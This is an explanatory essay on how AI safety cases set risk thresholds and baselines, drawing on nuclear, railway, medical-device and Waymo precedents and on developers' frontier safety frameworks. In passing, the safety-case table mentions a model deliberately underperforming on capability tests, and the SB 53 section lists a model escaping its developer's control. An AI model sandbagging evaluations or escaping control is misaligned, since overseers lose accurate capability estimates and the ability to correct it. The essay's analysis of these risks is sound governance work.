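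These figures are averages. If outages occur independently, the chance of at least one in six months is about 70% at the lower level of use and over 99.99% at the higher one. The officer who signs the claim is therefore accepting that an outage is likely, which is not obvious from the phrase "1 in 100,000".

The company could instead limit the expected number of outages per six months. If use grew tenfold, the agent would have to be ten times as reliable, with at most 1 outage in a million runs. Or the company could keep the limit per run and add a maximum number of runs to the conditions. A limit per run is easier to test, but a limit per period better protects the people outages would harm. Aviation's limit per flight hour and the nuclear industry's limits per year differ in the same way.

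### What a threshold has to specify

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), the first detailed account of risk thresholds for advanced AI, reviews the limits that several other industries use. It concludes that whoever sets a limit must first decide which harms it covers, over what period and in what area, and how directly the system must have caused them.

A limit can be higher when it covers more kinds of accident. US rules for rocket launches used to allow an expected 30 casualties per million launches from each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 per million for all three together. The new limit is more than three times as high as each old one, but the total permitted risk rose only from 90 to 100 per million.

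A threshold also depends on the period and area it covers. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period might suit AI companies because it fits the business year, but point out that developing a biological weapon can take several years. A limit on deaths within 12 months of a model's release could miss that harm. The US nuclear regulator's goal for individuals covers people within 1 mile of a plant, and its goal for the wider population covers those within 50 miles. An AI model has no equivalent boundary because people can use it, and be harmed by it, anywhere.

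A threshold must also make clear whether it covers one system or many. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, applies its limit for accidents that kill many people to a "single major industrial activity". *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which HSE published in 2001, uses that phrase for everything that inspectors assess as a single risk, such as all the chemical units that one company controls at one location. A company therefore can't increase the total risk it is allowed by dividing its site into smaller units.

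The server-agent claim covers one company. If a vendor sold the same agent to 1,000 companies that used it equally often, each company could sign a claim with 1.2 expected outages, for a total of 1,200. None of the 1,000 signatories would have accepted that total, and the vendor might not have signed anything.

### Limits for one person and limits for large accidents

Individual risk is the chance that a particular kind of person, such as a worker or a neighbour, comes to harm. Regulators usually calculate it for a hypothetical person who is more exposed than most. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) gives the example of someone who lives on the boundary of a nuclear site.

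A limit on individual risk protects people from bearing an unfair share of the danger, but it doesn't limit the total expected deaths. If ten people live near a plant and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of dying in an accident there, the expected number of deaths is 0.001 per year. If a million people each face a risk 100 times lower, or 1 in a million per year, the expected number is 1 per year, which is 1,000 times higher.

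A low average can also conceal a higher risk to some people. HSE calculated that gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain per year in the late 1990s, which is below the level it regards as broadly acceptable. But tenants whose landlords skipped safety checks faced a higher risk, and HSE still took enforcement action.

**Societal risk** is the risk of events that harm many people at once. Two systems can cause the same expected number of deaths in different ways, for example one death every year or 100 deaths in a single accident every century. To show the difference, engineers draw an FN curve, which plots the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill at least N people. A regulator can draw a limit on the same chart, and a system fails if its curve rises above the limit at any point.

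HSE fixes one point on such a limit by treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 per year. If the permitted frequency fell tenfold for every tenfold rise in deaths, the limit for an accident that kills 500 or more would be 1 in 50,000 per year. A regulator more averse to disasters could draw a steeper line.

The distinction matters for software that many companies share. The 1,000 companies in the earlier example could have 1,200 separate outages in six months, or a single faulty update could stop all their servers on the same afternoon. If the totals are equal, both cases count the same against a limit on the average rate. They are quite different for customers, who can switch to another supplier during separate outages.

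HSE's figure comes from studies of the industrial installations on Canvey Island, on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk "just tolerable" after improvements, rather than from a general theory of how much disaster a society should accept. HSE warns that the figure may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, so it can hardly be a ready-made limit for AI.

Limits on large accidents also vary enormously between countries. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, one British limit for accidents that kill 1,000 people treats 1 in 10,000 per year as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable. A Swiss limit puts the same boundaries at 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion. The limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch of an AI safety case, 1 in 10 million per year for at least 1,000 deaths, would be acceptable by the British standard and unacceptable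 by the Swiss one. (The British limit covers the transport of dangerous substances and the Swiss one covers tunnels and fixed installations, so part of the gap may reflect what they regulate.)

### Tolerability of risk and ALARP

ONR's pairs of nuclear targets reflect a broader British approach, the tolerability of risk framework. HSE first published it in February 1988 after a recommendation from Sir Frank Layfield, who had led a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station. The framework divides risks into three regions.

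| Region | Guideline for a person's risk of death per year | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | The activity must change or stop, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The activity can continue if its operator keeps the risk as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it periodically |
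| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | The regulator does not usually ask for more, but the operator must still take reasonably practicable precautions |

HSE distinguishes tolerable risks from acceptable ones. People put up with a tolerable risk to get a benefit such as a job or electricity, and they expect someone to keep working on reducing it.

According to HSE, the upper limits rarely constrain decisions. In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 21,000 for construction workers and 1 in 15,000 for those in mining and quarrying, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Most decisions therefore concern the middle region, where the main requirement is to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

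ALARP comes from a legal test that weighs a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it. An operator may leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble are grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The courts have never said how large a disproportion must be to count as gross. ONR has no formula either, but for high risks it starts from a factor of 10, a figure from evidence to the inquiry into the Sizewell B power station.

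Suppose a ventilation system would halve the yearly risk of death for 50 workers, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, and would last for 20 years:

- Deaths avoided: 50 × 20 × (1/10,000 − 1/20,000) = 0.05
- Value of avoiding them, at £1 million per death: £50,000
- Cost at which the disproportion becomes gross, if the factor is 10: £500,000

The £1 million is HSE's 2001 figure for the value of preventing a death, which it took from the appraisal of new roads. If the ventilation cost £300,000, it would fail an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Under ALARP, the employer would probably have to install it if inspectors considered the risk high enough to apply the factor of 10.

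HSE does not expect employers to do this arithmetic for every hazard. Its inspectors start with established good practice, which applies however brief the exposure. A machine that needs a guard must have one even if someone uses the machine for only a minute. By the same reasoning, a company that rarely ran the server agent could not let the agent delete databases just because it expected few outages.

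ALARP is difficult for a signatory because it is a continuing duty to make judgements, so no test result can show that a company has met it permanently. Koessler and colleagues report that critics also call it vague and blame it for excessive caution. An auditor can still check whether a company listed the available precautions, estimated what each would cost and achieve, and gave reasons for rejecting any.

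### Cost-benefit analysis and borrowed limits

Cost-benefit analysis can also set the limit itself. A greater benefit then justifies a greater risk, whereas the British framework rules out risks in its unacceptable region whatever the benefit. If each severe outage cost the company $500,000, the 1.2 outages expected in six months would cost $600,000, and the agent would be worth using if it saved more than that. This calculation works for the company's own losses but less well for customers' losses, because customers do not share the savings.

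Few regulators have set limits by a systematic analysis of this kind, according to Koessler and colleagues. Some looked at the risks people already accept, for instance when they drive, and most seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries. That may explain why so many rulebooks limit an individual's risk to 1 in a million per year. Agreement among regulators who copied each other is weaker evidence for a limit than agreement they reached independently.

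Shipping is an exception. Its regulators divided airlines' revenue, as a measure of economic benefit, by the number of aviation deaths and applied the ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because a scientific advance can be worth far more to society than the developer earns from it.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds for AI

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds rather than risk thresholds. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, such as at most a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. If a model reaches that threshold, the developer must strengthen safeguards before releasing the model or, in some cases, continuing to train it. Laws also use compute thresholds, which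 are based on the number of calculations used in training, but Koessler and colleagues consider these suitable only for identifying models that deserve closer examination.

The main argument for risk thresholds is that they limit risk itself, which is what people care about. They also make different dangers comparable. A developer that sets separate capability thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons may tolerate a far higher risk from one than from the other without anyone noticing, because the two thresholds have no common unit. Fixing a risk threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company to see an estimate and then decide that it is acceptable.

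The company must then estimate the risk, which is hard because there is little data on disasters caused by AI and no single organisation has all the relevant information. Developers know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might want to misuse them. A company with a release date to meet also has a reason to produce a low estimate. Fixing the limit in advance strengthens that incentive, because the estimate is then the only number the company can adjust.

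Deliberate misuse also makes a threshold harder to set. ONR uses numerical targets for accidents at nuclear sites but not for sabotage or theft, because an "intelligent adversary" plans ahead in ways that do not suit numerical estimates. Many of the disasters that AI developers worry about also require an adversary. A risk threshold for AI misuse would therefore need the kind of numerical estimate that ONR, with decades of experience in quantifying risk, has chosen not to use for sabotage or theft.

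As a compromise, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. Until risk estimates become more reliable, companies should use them to inform these decisions but not to settle them. Koessler and colleagues also think that regulators, rather than companies, are the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk society should accept.

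The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, reached a similar view of the practical difficulties. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) reported that capability thresholds had become the most common kind and called them an "effective compromise", but acknowledged that they can miss how people use a model after release. For example, if the company runs the server agent ten times as often, the agent's ability stays the same, so a capability threshold would miss the change. The Forum also described an approach from Meta, which starts from intolerable outcomes and tests whether a model could uniquely enable a scenario that leads to them.

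By 2026, researchers had developed methods for estimating the risks more directly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. One method breaks an attack into steps, estimates the probability of each step with and without AI, and combines the results into an expected yearly loss. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities, to estimate whether the overall risk has crossed a limit.

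Both methods need numbers that existing tests do not supply, so experts have to estimate them. A benchmark measures whether an AI model has an ability, not how often someone will use it to cause harm. Most current risk models also treat the steps of an attack as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Correcting for this quickly gets harder as a risk model grows, because five parameters form ten pairs that might be related and ten parameters form 45.

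The most serious problem for setting thresholds is that any model covers only some of the ways harm could occur. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many existing methods may in effect give a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can show that a system exceeds the threshold, but not that it meets it. If the threshold is 1 in 10,000 per year and the modelled scenarios add up to 1 in 5,000, the system is over the threshold, assuming the estimates are right. If the modelled scenarios add up to 1 in 100,000, unmodelled ones could still put the system over.

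These numbers can still be useful, because even a rough model can show which step of an attack matters most. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) gathered experts from government, industry and universities, who favoured quantitative risk tiers where possible and systematic qualitative analysis elsewhere. But a signatory who treats a model's output as the total risk is accepting more risk than the document states.

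### From a risk limit to a test score

To turn a risk threshold into a capability threshold, a developer needs a model of how an ability leads to harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator allows an AI model to add at most one successful attack on critical infrastructure every ten years, or 0.1 per year. If unskilled attackers make 200 attempts per year, the AI may raise the chance of success by at most:

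0.1 ÷ 200 = 1 in 2,000 per attempt

The developer must then find the test score at which a model would raise an attacker's chances by that much, and keep the model's score below it. If attackers made 2,000 attempts per year, the permitted increase would fall to 1 in 20,000, and the maximum score would have to fall too. The maximum score therefore depends on how many attacks people attempt each year, which no test of the model can measure.

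*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through this chain for cyberattacks. The template is for an inability argument, in which the developer argues that a model could not cause unacceptable harm even without safeguards. Its top-level objective, that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, has no numerical limit because the authors thought that linking test results to one would imply a rigour that nobody could yet achieve.

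| Step | Content in the template | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | No unacceptable cyber risk | "Unacceptable" has no figure |
| Risk model | The AI helps a technical non-expert attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could | Attack methods may be secret, and new kinds of attack may not resemble known ones |
| Test tasks | Exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses in software | The developer has a reason to choose tasks that the model does badly |
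| Maximum score | The level of a cybersecurity apprentice | Volunteers in a study may not try as hard as real attackers |
| Evaluation | Run the model on the tasks with good prompts, tools and extra training | Testers may fail to bring out its full ability, or the model may underperform deliberately |

The template starts with the easiest harmful scenario. The reasoning is that if a model can't help a beginner reach the level of an apprentice, it is unlikely to enable anything more sophisticated. For new kinds of attack, which nobody can test in advance, the template relies on monitoring, a procedure for revising the case and a plan for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues note that a developer would have strong commercial reasons not to carry out that plan.

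The maximum score is based on human performance. Researchers could give the exercises to non-experts and apprentices who can use only internet search. If the non-experts solved 15% of the exercises and the apprentices solved 40%, the limit would be 40%. A model that helped non-experts solve 30% would stay below the limit, even though it had doubled their score.

Whether that result is safe depends on how the exercises relate to real attacks and on how many people would use the model for them. A thousand slightly better attackers might do more damage than one attacker who reached the level of an apprentice. The template from Goemans and colleagues limits the skill that a model adds but not the number of times it adds it, so the argument leaves out exposure. They recognise this gap and call for methods that account for more frequent attacks as well as more skilful ones.

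The template also treats each claim as either true or false. If the conclusion needed five independent claims and each was 90% likely to be true, the chance that all five were true would be only 59%. A case can therefore look well supported at every step while its conclusion remains doubtful. Goemans and colleagues suggest assigning probabilities to the claims, which would at least let the person signing see how the uncertainty accumulates.

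### What the EU Code and California's law specify

The acceptance criteria in the safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) cover large-scale risks, which the chapter calls "systemic risks". According to CSET, developers are supposed to release a model only if every one of these risks is at an acceptable level.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises Measure 4.1 of the Code as requiring developers to set a clear, measurable threshold for each systemic risk they identify and to explain how it guides their decisions. The Code also requires a safety margin when developers apply these thresholds. For example, a developer that believed a model became dangerous at a score of 40% might set the limit at 30%, because its testers could have missed some of the model's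 ability and users might later find better ways to draw it out.

The margin makes up for some of the weak links between a test score and a risk. How much it helps depends on its size, which the developer chooses. The sample text in METR's example framework refers to "appropriate safety margins to account for uncertainty". An auditor could check this only if the company replaced "appropriate" with a figure. The auditor could then ask how the company chose that figure, which might be based on how much earlier models improved in the months after their release.

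The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, defines the harm more exactly. It requires leading developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, meaning a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

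The law's threshold applies to harm from a single incident, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Ten incidents that each killed ten people would not meet it unless one of them caused more than $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the kinds of incident covered, which include expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human intervention, and a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

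SB 53, which Jackson and colleagues cite as part of a shift towards measurable risk thresholds, has a definition that measures severity but not likelihood. HSE's limit for industrial accidents uses almost the same number of casualties, 50 or more deaths, but adds a frequency of 1 in 5,000 per year. SB 53's phrase "foreseeable and material" might describe a risk of 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. If two developers published those two estimates for the same kind of attack, a reader could not tell from the definition whether either was too high.

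### When a claim says only "acceptable" or "low"

Goemans and colleagues reasonably argue for leaving out a number that nobody can support. A made-up rate can mislead a signatory more than an honest "low" does. But using the word "low" has a drawback that becomes clear when something goes wrong.

Suppose the chief technology officer signs a statement that the server agent's risk is "low", and the agent then causes six severe outages in 120,000 runs. No number of outages would show that the statement was false, just as none would disprove "the agent has been tested and is safe". If the statement instead set a limit of one severe outage per 100,000 runs, the auditor would have good reason to reject it. An agent exactly at that limit would cause six or more severe outages in only about 0.15% of periods of 120,000 runs, assuming outages occur independently.

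The officer who signs also can't tell whether they are accepting one outage or twenty, or whether the decision still stands when use grows tenfold. If an estimate comes back higher than expected, the claim doesn't require anyone to reconsider, because whoever wrote "low" can decide that the new estimate is also low.

A developer that cannot defend a numerical rate can still sign a claim that is more useful than a word such as "low". It could state that a named model scored below the apprentice level on named exercises, with the prompts, tools and extra training that its testers used, and that the limit includes a margin of ten percentage points. The signatory would still have to judge what the test result implies about attacks, but an auditor could repeat the test and find that the model scores too high.

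## What is the risk compared with?

The threshold in the server-agent claim limits how often the agent may cause an outage, but it does not show whether the company would have fewer outages if its engineers kept doing the work. Showing that requires a baseline, in this case the engineers' own outage rate. Absolute risk is the total risk a system poses, with no comparison. Marginal risk is the risk the system adds to a stated baseline, and it is negative when the system is safer than the baseline.

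If the agent causes 1 severe outage in 100,000 runs and the engineers caused 2, the agent's marginal risk is −1 per 100,000. The same agent's marginal risk is +1 per 100,000 if the alternative is that nobody changes the servers.

| Baseline | For the server agent | What the comparison can miss |
|---|---|---|
| No system | Nobody makes the changes | The cost of leaving the work undone |
| Human performance | Staff engineers in 2025 | Whether people and agent did the same jobs |
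| Previous version | Version 2 of the agent | Small increases that add up over many versions |
| Competitors' systems | Agents from other vendors | Whether any of them is safe enough |
| Frozen date | The tools and staff of a stated year | Safer alternatives that have appeared since |

The size of the baseline also matters when a claim gives the added risk as a percentage. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise would matter far more for heart attacks than for shark attacks, because heart attacks kill many more people. They recommend stating the increase in absolute terms, such as extra deaths per year.

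### Railways: at least as good as the existing system

French railway engineers use a rule called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good". It requires a new train or metro system to have no more overall risk than an equivalent existing one. The European railway standard EN 50126 describes the rule alongside ALARP, and French regulations use a close variant.

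If a new system has to be "globally at least equivalent" in safety to the one it replaces, designers can accept more of one danger in exchange for less of another. Suppose, with invented figures, that an old metro line has four deaths per billion journeys from platform falls and two from collisions. A driverless replacement with platform doors has one from falls and three from collisions. Collision deaths rise by half, but the new line passes because the total drops from six to four. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off in general risk management under the same name. The trade is harder to defend if passengers get the benefit and track workers bear the new risk, because the total does not show who is in danger.

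EN 50126 also describes a German rule that compares a technical system's risk with the lowest natural death rate at any age, about 2 in 10,000 per year for children between 5 and 15. The system may add at most a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000 per year. Because the rule needs no earlier railway for comparison, the baseline stays the same even if existing railways are dangerous.

EU Regulation 402/2013, which covers significant changes to railways, is more precise about what counts as a fair comparison. The company proposing a change can justify the risk from each hazard by following an accepted code of practice, estimating the risk explicitly or comparing the new system with a "reference system". The reference system must meet four conditions:

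- It has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval in the country concerned.
- It has similar functions and interfaces.
- It runs under similar operating conditions.
- It runs in a similar environment.

If all four hold, the company can treat the hazards that the reference system covers as acceptable and adopt the safety requirements that control them. Where the new system differs, the company must show that it is at least as safe as the reference system or add protection. So a signalling system that has worked for years on a quiet rural line would not be enough to justify one for a city tunnel with a train every two minutes.

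Requiring that the system used for comparison "would still qualify for approval" prevents a gradual decline in standards. An old system may still be running legally only because replacing it is expensive, and a company can't use such a system to justify a new one that today's authorities would reject.

### Medical devices: chains of comparisons

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most moderate-risk medical devices under a procedure called 510(k). The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

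Congress created this route in 1976, and devices already on sale then could serve as predicates without FDA review. Each newly cleared device can also become a predicate. A manufacturer in 2026 may therefore compare its product with one from 2019, whose maker compared it with one from 2011, and so on back to a device that nobody tested by modern standards. The US Supreme Court, quoting a lower court, described the process in 1996 as "focused on equivalence, not safety".

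*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the DePuy ASR XL's chain of predicates through 95 devices over more than five decades. Some of the early devices had failed so often that surgeons had stopped using them. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide in 2010, after British data showed that about one in eight patients needed another operation within five years.

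Even when each comparison in such a chain is reasonable, the last device may differ from the first in a way that matters, and no reviewer has to compare the two. The chain also preserves mistakes, because the law excludes a predicate that the FDA has removed from the market but not necessarily one that its maker has voluntarily recalled. In 2023 the FDA proposed that manufacturers choose predicates without unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls, which is similar to the first condition in the railway regulation.

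The procedure avoids requiring a full clinical trial for every new model of a familiar device, which would be expensive and delay useful improvements. A well-understood predicate can justify less testing, but only if somebody once established that the predicate was safe.

### Waymo and human drivers

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, compares its cars with human drivers. Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, the company found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026).

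Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, explain the method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. Waymo has to report its crashes to the federal government, so its crash counts are public. For human drivers, the researchers used police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the same areas. They left out freeways, where the driverless service was not then operating, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drove most.

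The researchers also adjusted for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that police never hear about. They divided the recorded human rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 92% fewer with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists.

The correction can't explain most of the difference between Waymo and human drivers. If the 2026 figure includes the same correction, Waymo's rate is 18% of the corrected human rate and about 26% of the uncorrected one, which is still a reduction of about 74%. Critics can reasonably object to the correction, though, because it raises the human rate and rests on an estimate.

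A more serious objection is that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and many old cars without modern safety equipment. In 2022, Waymo researchers simulated a driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, this ideal driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's system avoided 75%. Waymo's system still did better, but by much less than the company's comparison with average drivers suggests. The average is the right baseline for deciding whether a city's streets get safer when driverless cars replace typical traffic, but not for deciding whether those cars are safer than a careful professional driver.

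The average driver may not be the right comparison either, because some robotaxi passengers would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home. Cheap robotaxis could also make people travel more, which would offset some of the safety benefit, but at 82% fewer crashes per mile, travel would have to grow more than fivefold to cancel it. The injury figures are also weak evidence about deaths. Human drivers would be expected to cause only about three deaths over 270 million miles, so a reliable comparison would need more miles.

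### When the baseline is uncertain

Waymo can draw on police records from millions of human drivers, but the company with the server agent has only its own incident log. If the staff rate of 2 in 100,000 comes from 4 severe outages in 200,000 changes, a count that small could easily have been two or eight in a year when the engineers worked just as carefully.

Assuming outages occur independently, the standard 95% interval for an observed count of 4 runs from about 1.1 to 10.2. Dividing by 200,000 changes gives:

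- Lower end: 1.1 ÷ 200,000 = about 0.5 per 100,000
- Upper end: 10.2 ÷ 200,000 = about 5 per 100,000

The agent's limit is 1 per 100,000, which lies inside this range. If the engineers' true rate was 5 per 100,000, the agent causes at most a fifth as many outages. If it was 0.5, an agent at its limit would cause twice as many. The company can say that the agent meets its threshold, but it hasn't established that the agent is better than the staff.

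A larger log would narrow the interval for the staff rate. If it recorded 40 outages in 2 million changes, the rate would still be 2 per 100,000, but the interval would be about 1.4 to 2.7, entirely above the agent's limit.

More data would not make the comparison fair if the agent and the engineers did different jobs. Engineers may have kept the difficult migrations and given the agent routine updates, in which case its lower rate could reflect easier work. Waymo's researchers matched roads and areas to avoid this sort of problem. An auditor should expect the company to match its tasks in the same way, for example by comparing payment changes with payment changes. The rates can also mislead if they use different units. If one run of the agent makes three changes, 1 outage per 100,000 runs is a third of an outage per 100,000 changes.

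### Frozen and moving baselines for AI

Researchers who model AI risk often use a world without AI as their baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk in each scenario without language models, using historical frequencies, past incidents and expert review, and then calculates how much risk the models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does the same for attacks such as ransomware against small businesses. It defines marginal risk as the difference in risk between a world where attackers get no significant benefit from AI and one where all of them use it fully.

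That comparison measures the risk that AI as a whole adds, but not how much of it comes from any one model. In scenarios where an AI system escapes human control, the risk without AI is zero, so the marginal risk equals the absolute risk.

Developers more often test uplift, meaning how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model's help. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), these tests usually compare the model with internet search, though a comparison with other available models can also be useful when assessing a new release. The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured uplift. If volunteers complete 10% of the steps with a search engine, 30% with existing models and 32% with the new one, the new model adds 22 percentage points compared with search but 2 compared with existing models.

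Ziosi and colleagues criticise developers for using baselines inconsistently. Some compare their models with human performance, others with an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. When the baseline keeps changing, total risk can rise without anyone noticing, which they call a "boiling frog" dynamic. They attribute part of the problem to the lack of a shared baseline, which also makes companies' claims hard to compare.

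The arithmetic is the same as for chains of medical devices. Suppose a developer approves each new model if it is at most 10% riskier than the last, and every release uses the full allowance:

| Release | Risk compared with the original model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 times |
| 2 | 1.21 times |
| 5 | 1.61 times |
| 10 | 1.1¹⁰ = 2.59 times |

Suppose a company approves a new model if its risk is at most 10% higher than the previous model's. If every release uses the full margin, the risk after ten releases is 2.6 times the original, even though every approval complied with the rule. If the company had compared each new model with the original, the second release would have failed. The marginal-risk pattern in Lee and colleagues' library has this weakness whenever the comparator is the previous version, because it accepts a new system that is worse by no more than a set margin. *Intolerable Risk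 Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that baselines taken from existing models could easily lead to exponential growth in risk.

Tying the baseline to a specific year prevents this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a threshold for models that give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Its threshold for speeding up AI research uses the company's researchers in 2024 as the baseline. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and EU rules, keeps the 2021 baseline for biological and chemical threats.

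Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a later baseline year. One threshold concerns models that could replace the few world-leading specialists (hundreds, for example) whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what "otherwise" means. Anthropic's baseline therefore includes chatbots, while OpenAI's 2021 baseline predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A model that adds a great deal to the tools of 2021 could add much less to those of 2023.

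A baseline fixed at a past date, such as 2021, gets harder to reproduce with time. Volunteers in a 2026 experiment have probably used chatbots for years, and taking the chatbots away won't make them forget what they learned. The comparison also stops matching the decision the signatory has to make. If everyone already has access to a dangerous capability, a comparison with 2021 shows how much risk has built up since then, but not how much one more release would add, and the signatory needs both figures.

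### One developer among several

Suppose an attacker without AI has a 1% chance of carrying out a particular attack, and any one of five models, each sold by a different developer, would raise that to 5%. If one developer withdraws its model, it loses the revenue, but the attacker uses another model and the chance stays at 5%.

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keeping the absolute risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other companies did. Its current policy treats risk as a collective action problem, because the overall risk depends on several developers. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry.

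All five developers can use the same reasoning. Each can truthfully report that its model adds nothing to the 5% chance, given the other four. Yet together the models have raised the chance by four percentage points, and no company's claim includes any of that increase. Koessler and colleagues warn that counting competitors' expected systems in the baseline could lead every company to behave recklessly, partly because it expects the others to.

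Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its own risks are relatively lower, given the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. Anthropic may be unable to avoid the risks from other companies' models, but the industry could avoid them collectively, as could a government with the power to regulate it. British nuclear regulation avoids this problem by making reactors on the same site share one limit, but no one has the authority to impose a shared limit on all AI developers.

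The argument also assumes that one developer's restraint would not change what the others do, which is doubtful in this industry. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that many companies modelled their safety frameworks on Anthropic's, and they worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change of policy to weaken their own frameworks. If companies copy each other's commitments, a company that lowers its safeguards adds risk beyond that from its own models.

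Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the change more favourably than they first had. Anthropic's policy had contained an exception for competitors since 2023, at first only for an "extreme emergency" and later for a rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. If the company had kept a promise to pause with such an exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Williams and Freund prefer a company that is open about its limits to one with commitments it won't keep. However, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if others fell behind. For future models, it now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do or if it has a clear lead. It has kept its existing safeguards.

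If Anthropic concludes that the industry's absolute risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify proceeding, the policy also requires it to publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it sees in continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation. The board must approve the report if the marginal-risk argument plays a major role. Anthropic also says it will acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. In the example of the five developers, readers would then see the 5% absolute risk as well as the zero marginal risk.

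Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its required safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and must acknowledge it publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

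The last condition doesn't let OpenAI lower its safeguards to the level of the weakest competitor's, but it does let OpenAI come close. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 60%, OpenAI could satisfy the condition by stopping 61%. The share of dangerous requests that got through would rise from 1 in 100 to 39 in 100. Whether the first condition would prevent this depends on how many attackers could have used the rival's model instead.

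Competitors also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions, because its safety advisory group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework therefore measures a model's biological capability against a fixed baseline but judges its safeguards partly against one that changes as other companies' models change.

This clause may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI considered the framework unsuited to the systems it was building. OpenAI was still using the framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* classified Astra as having reached the critical level for cybersecurity.

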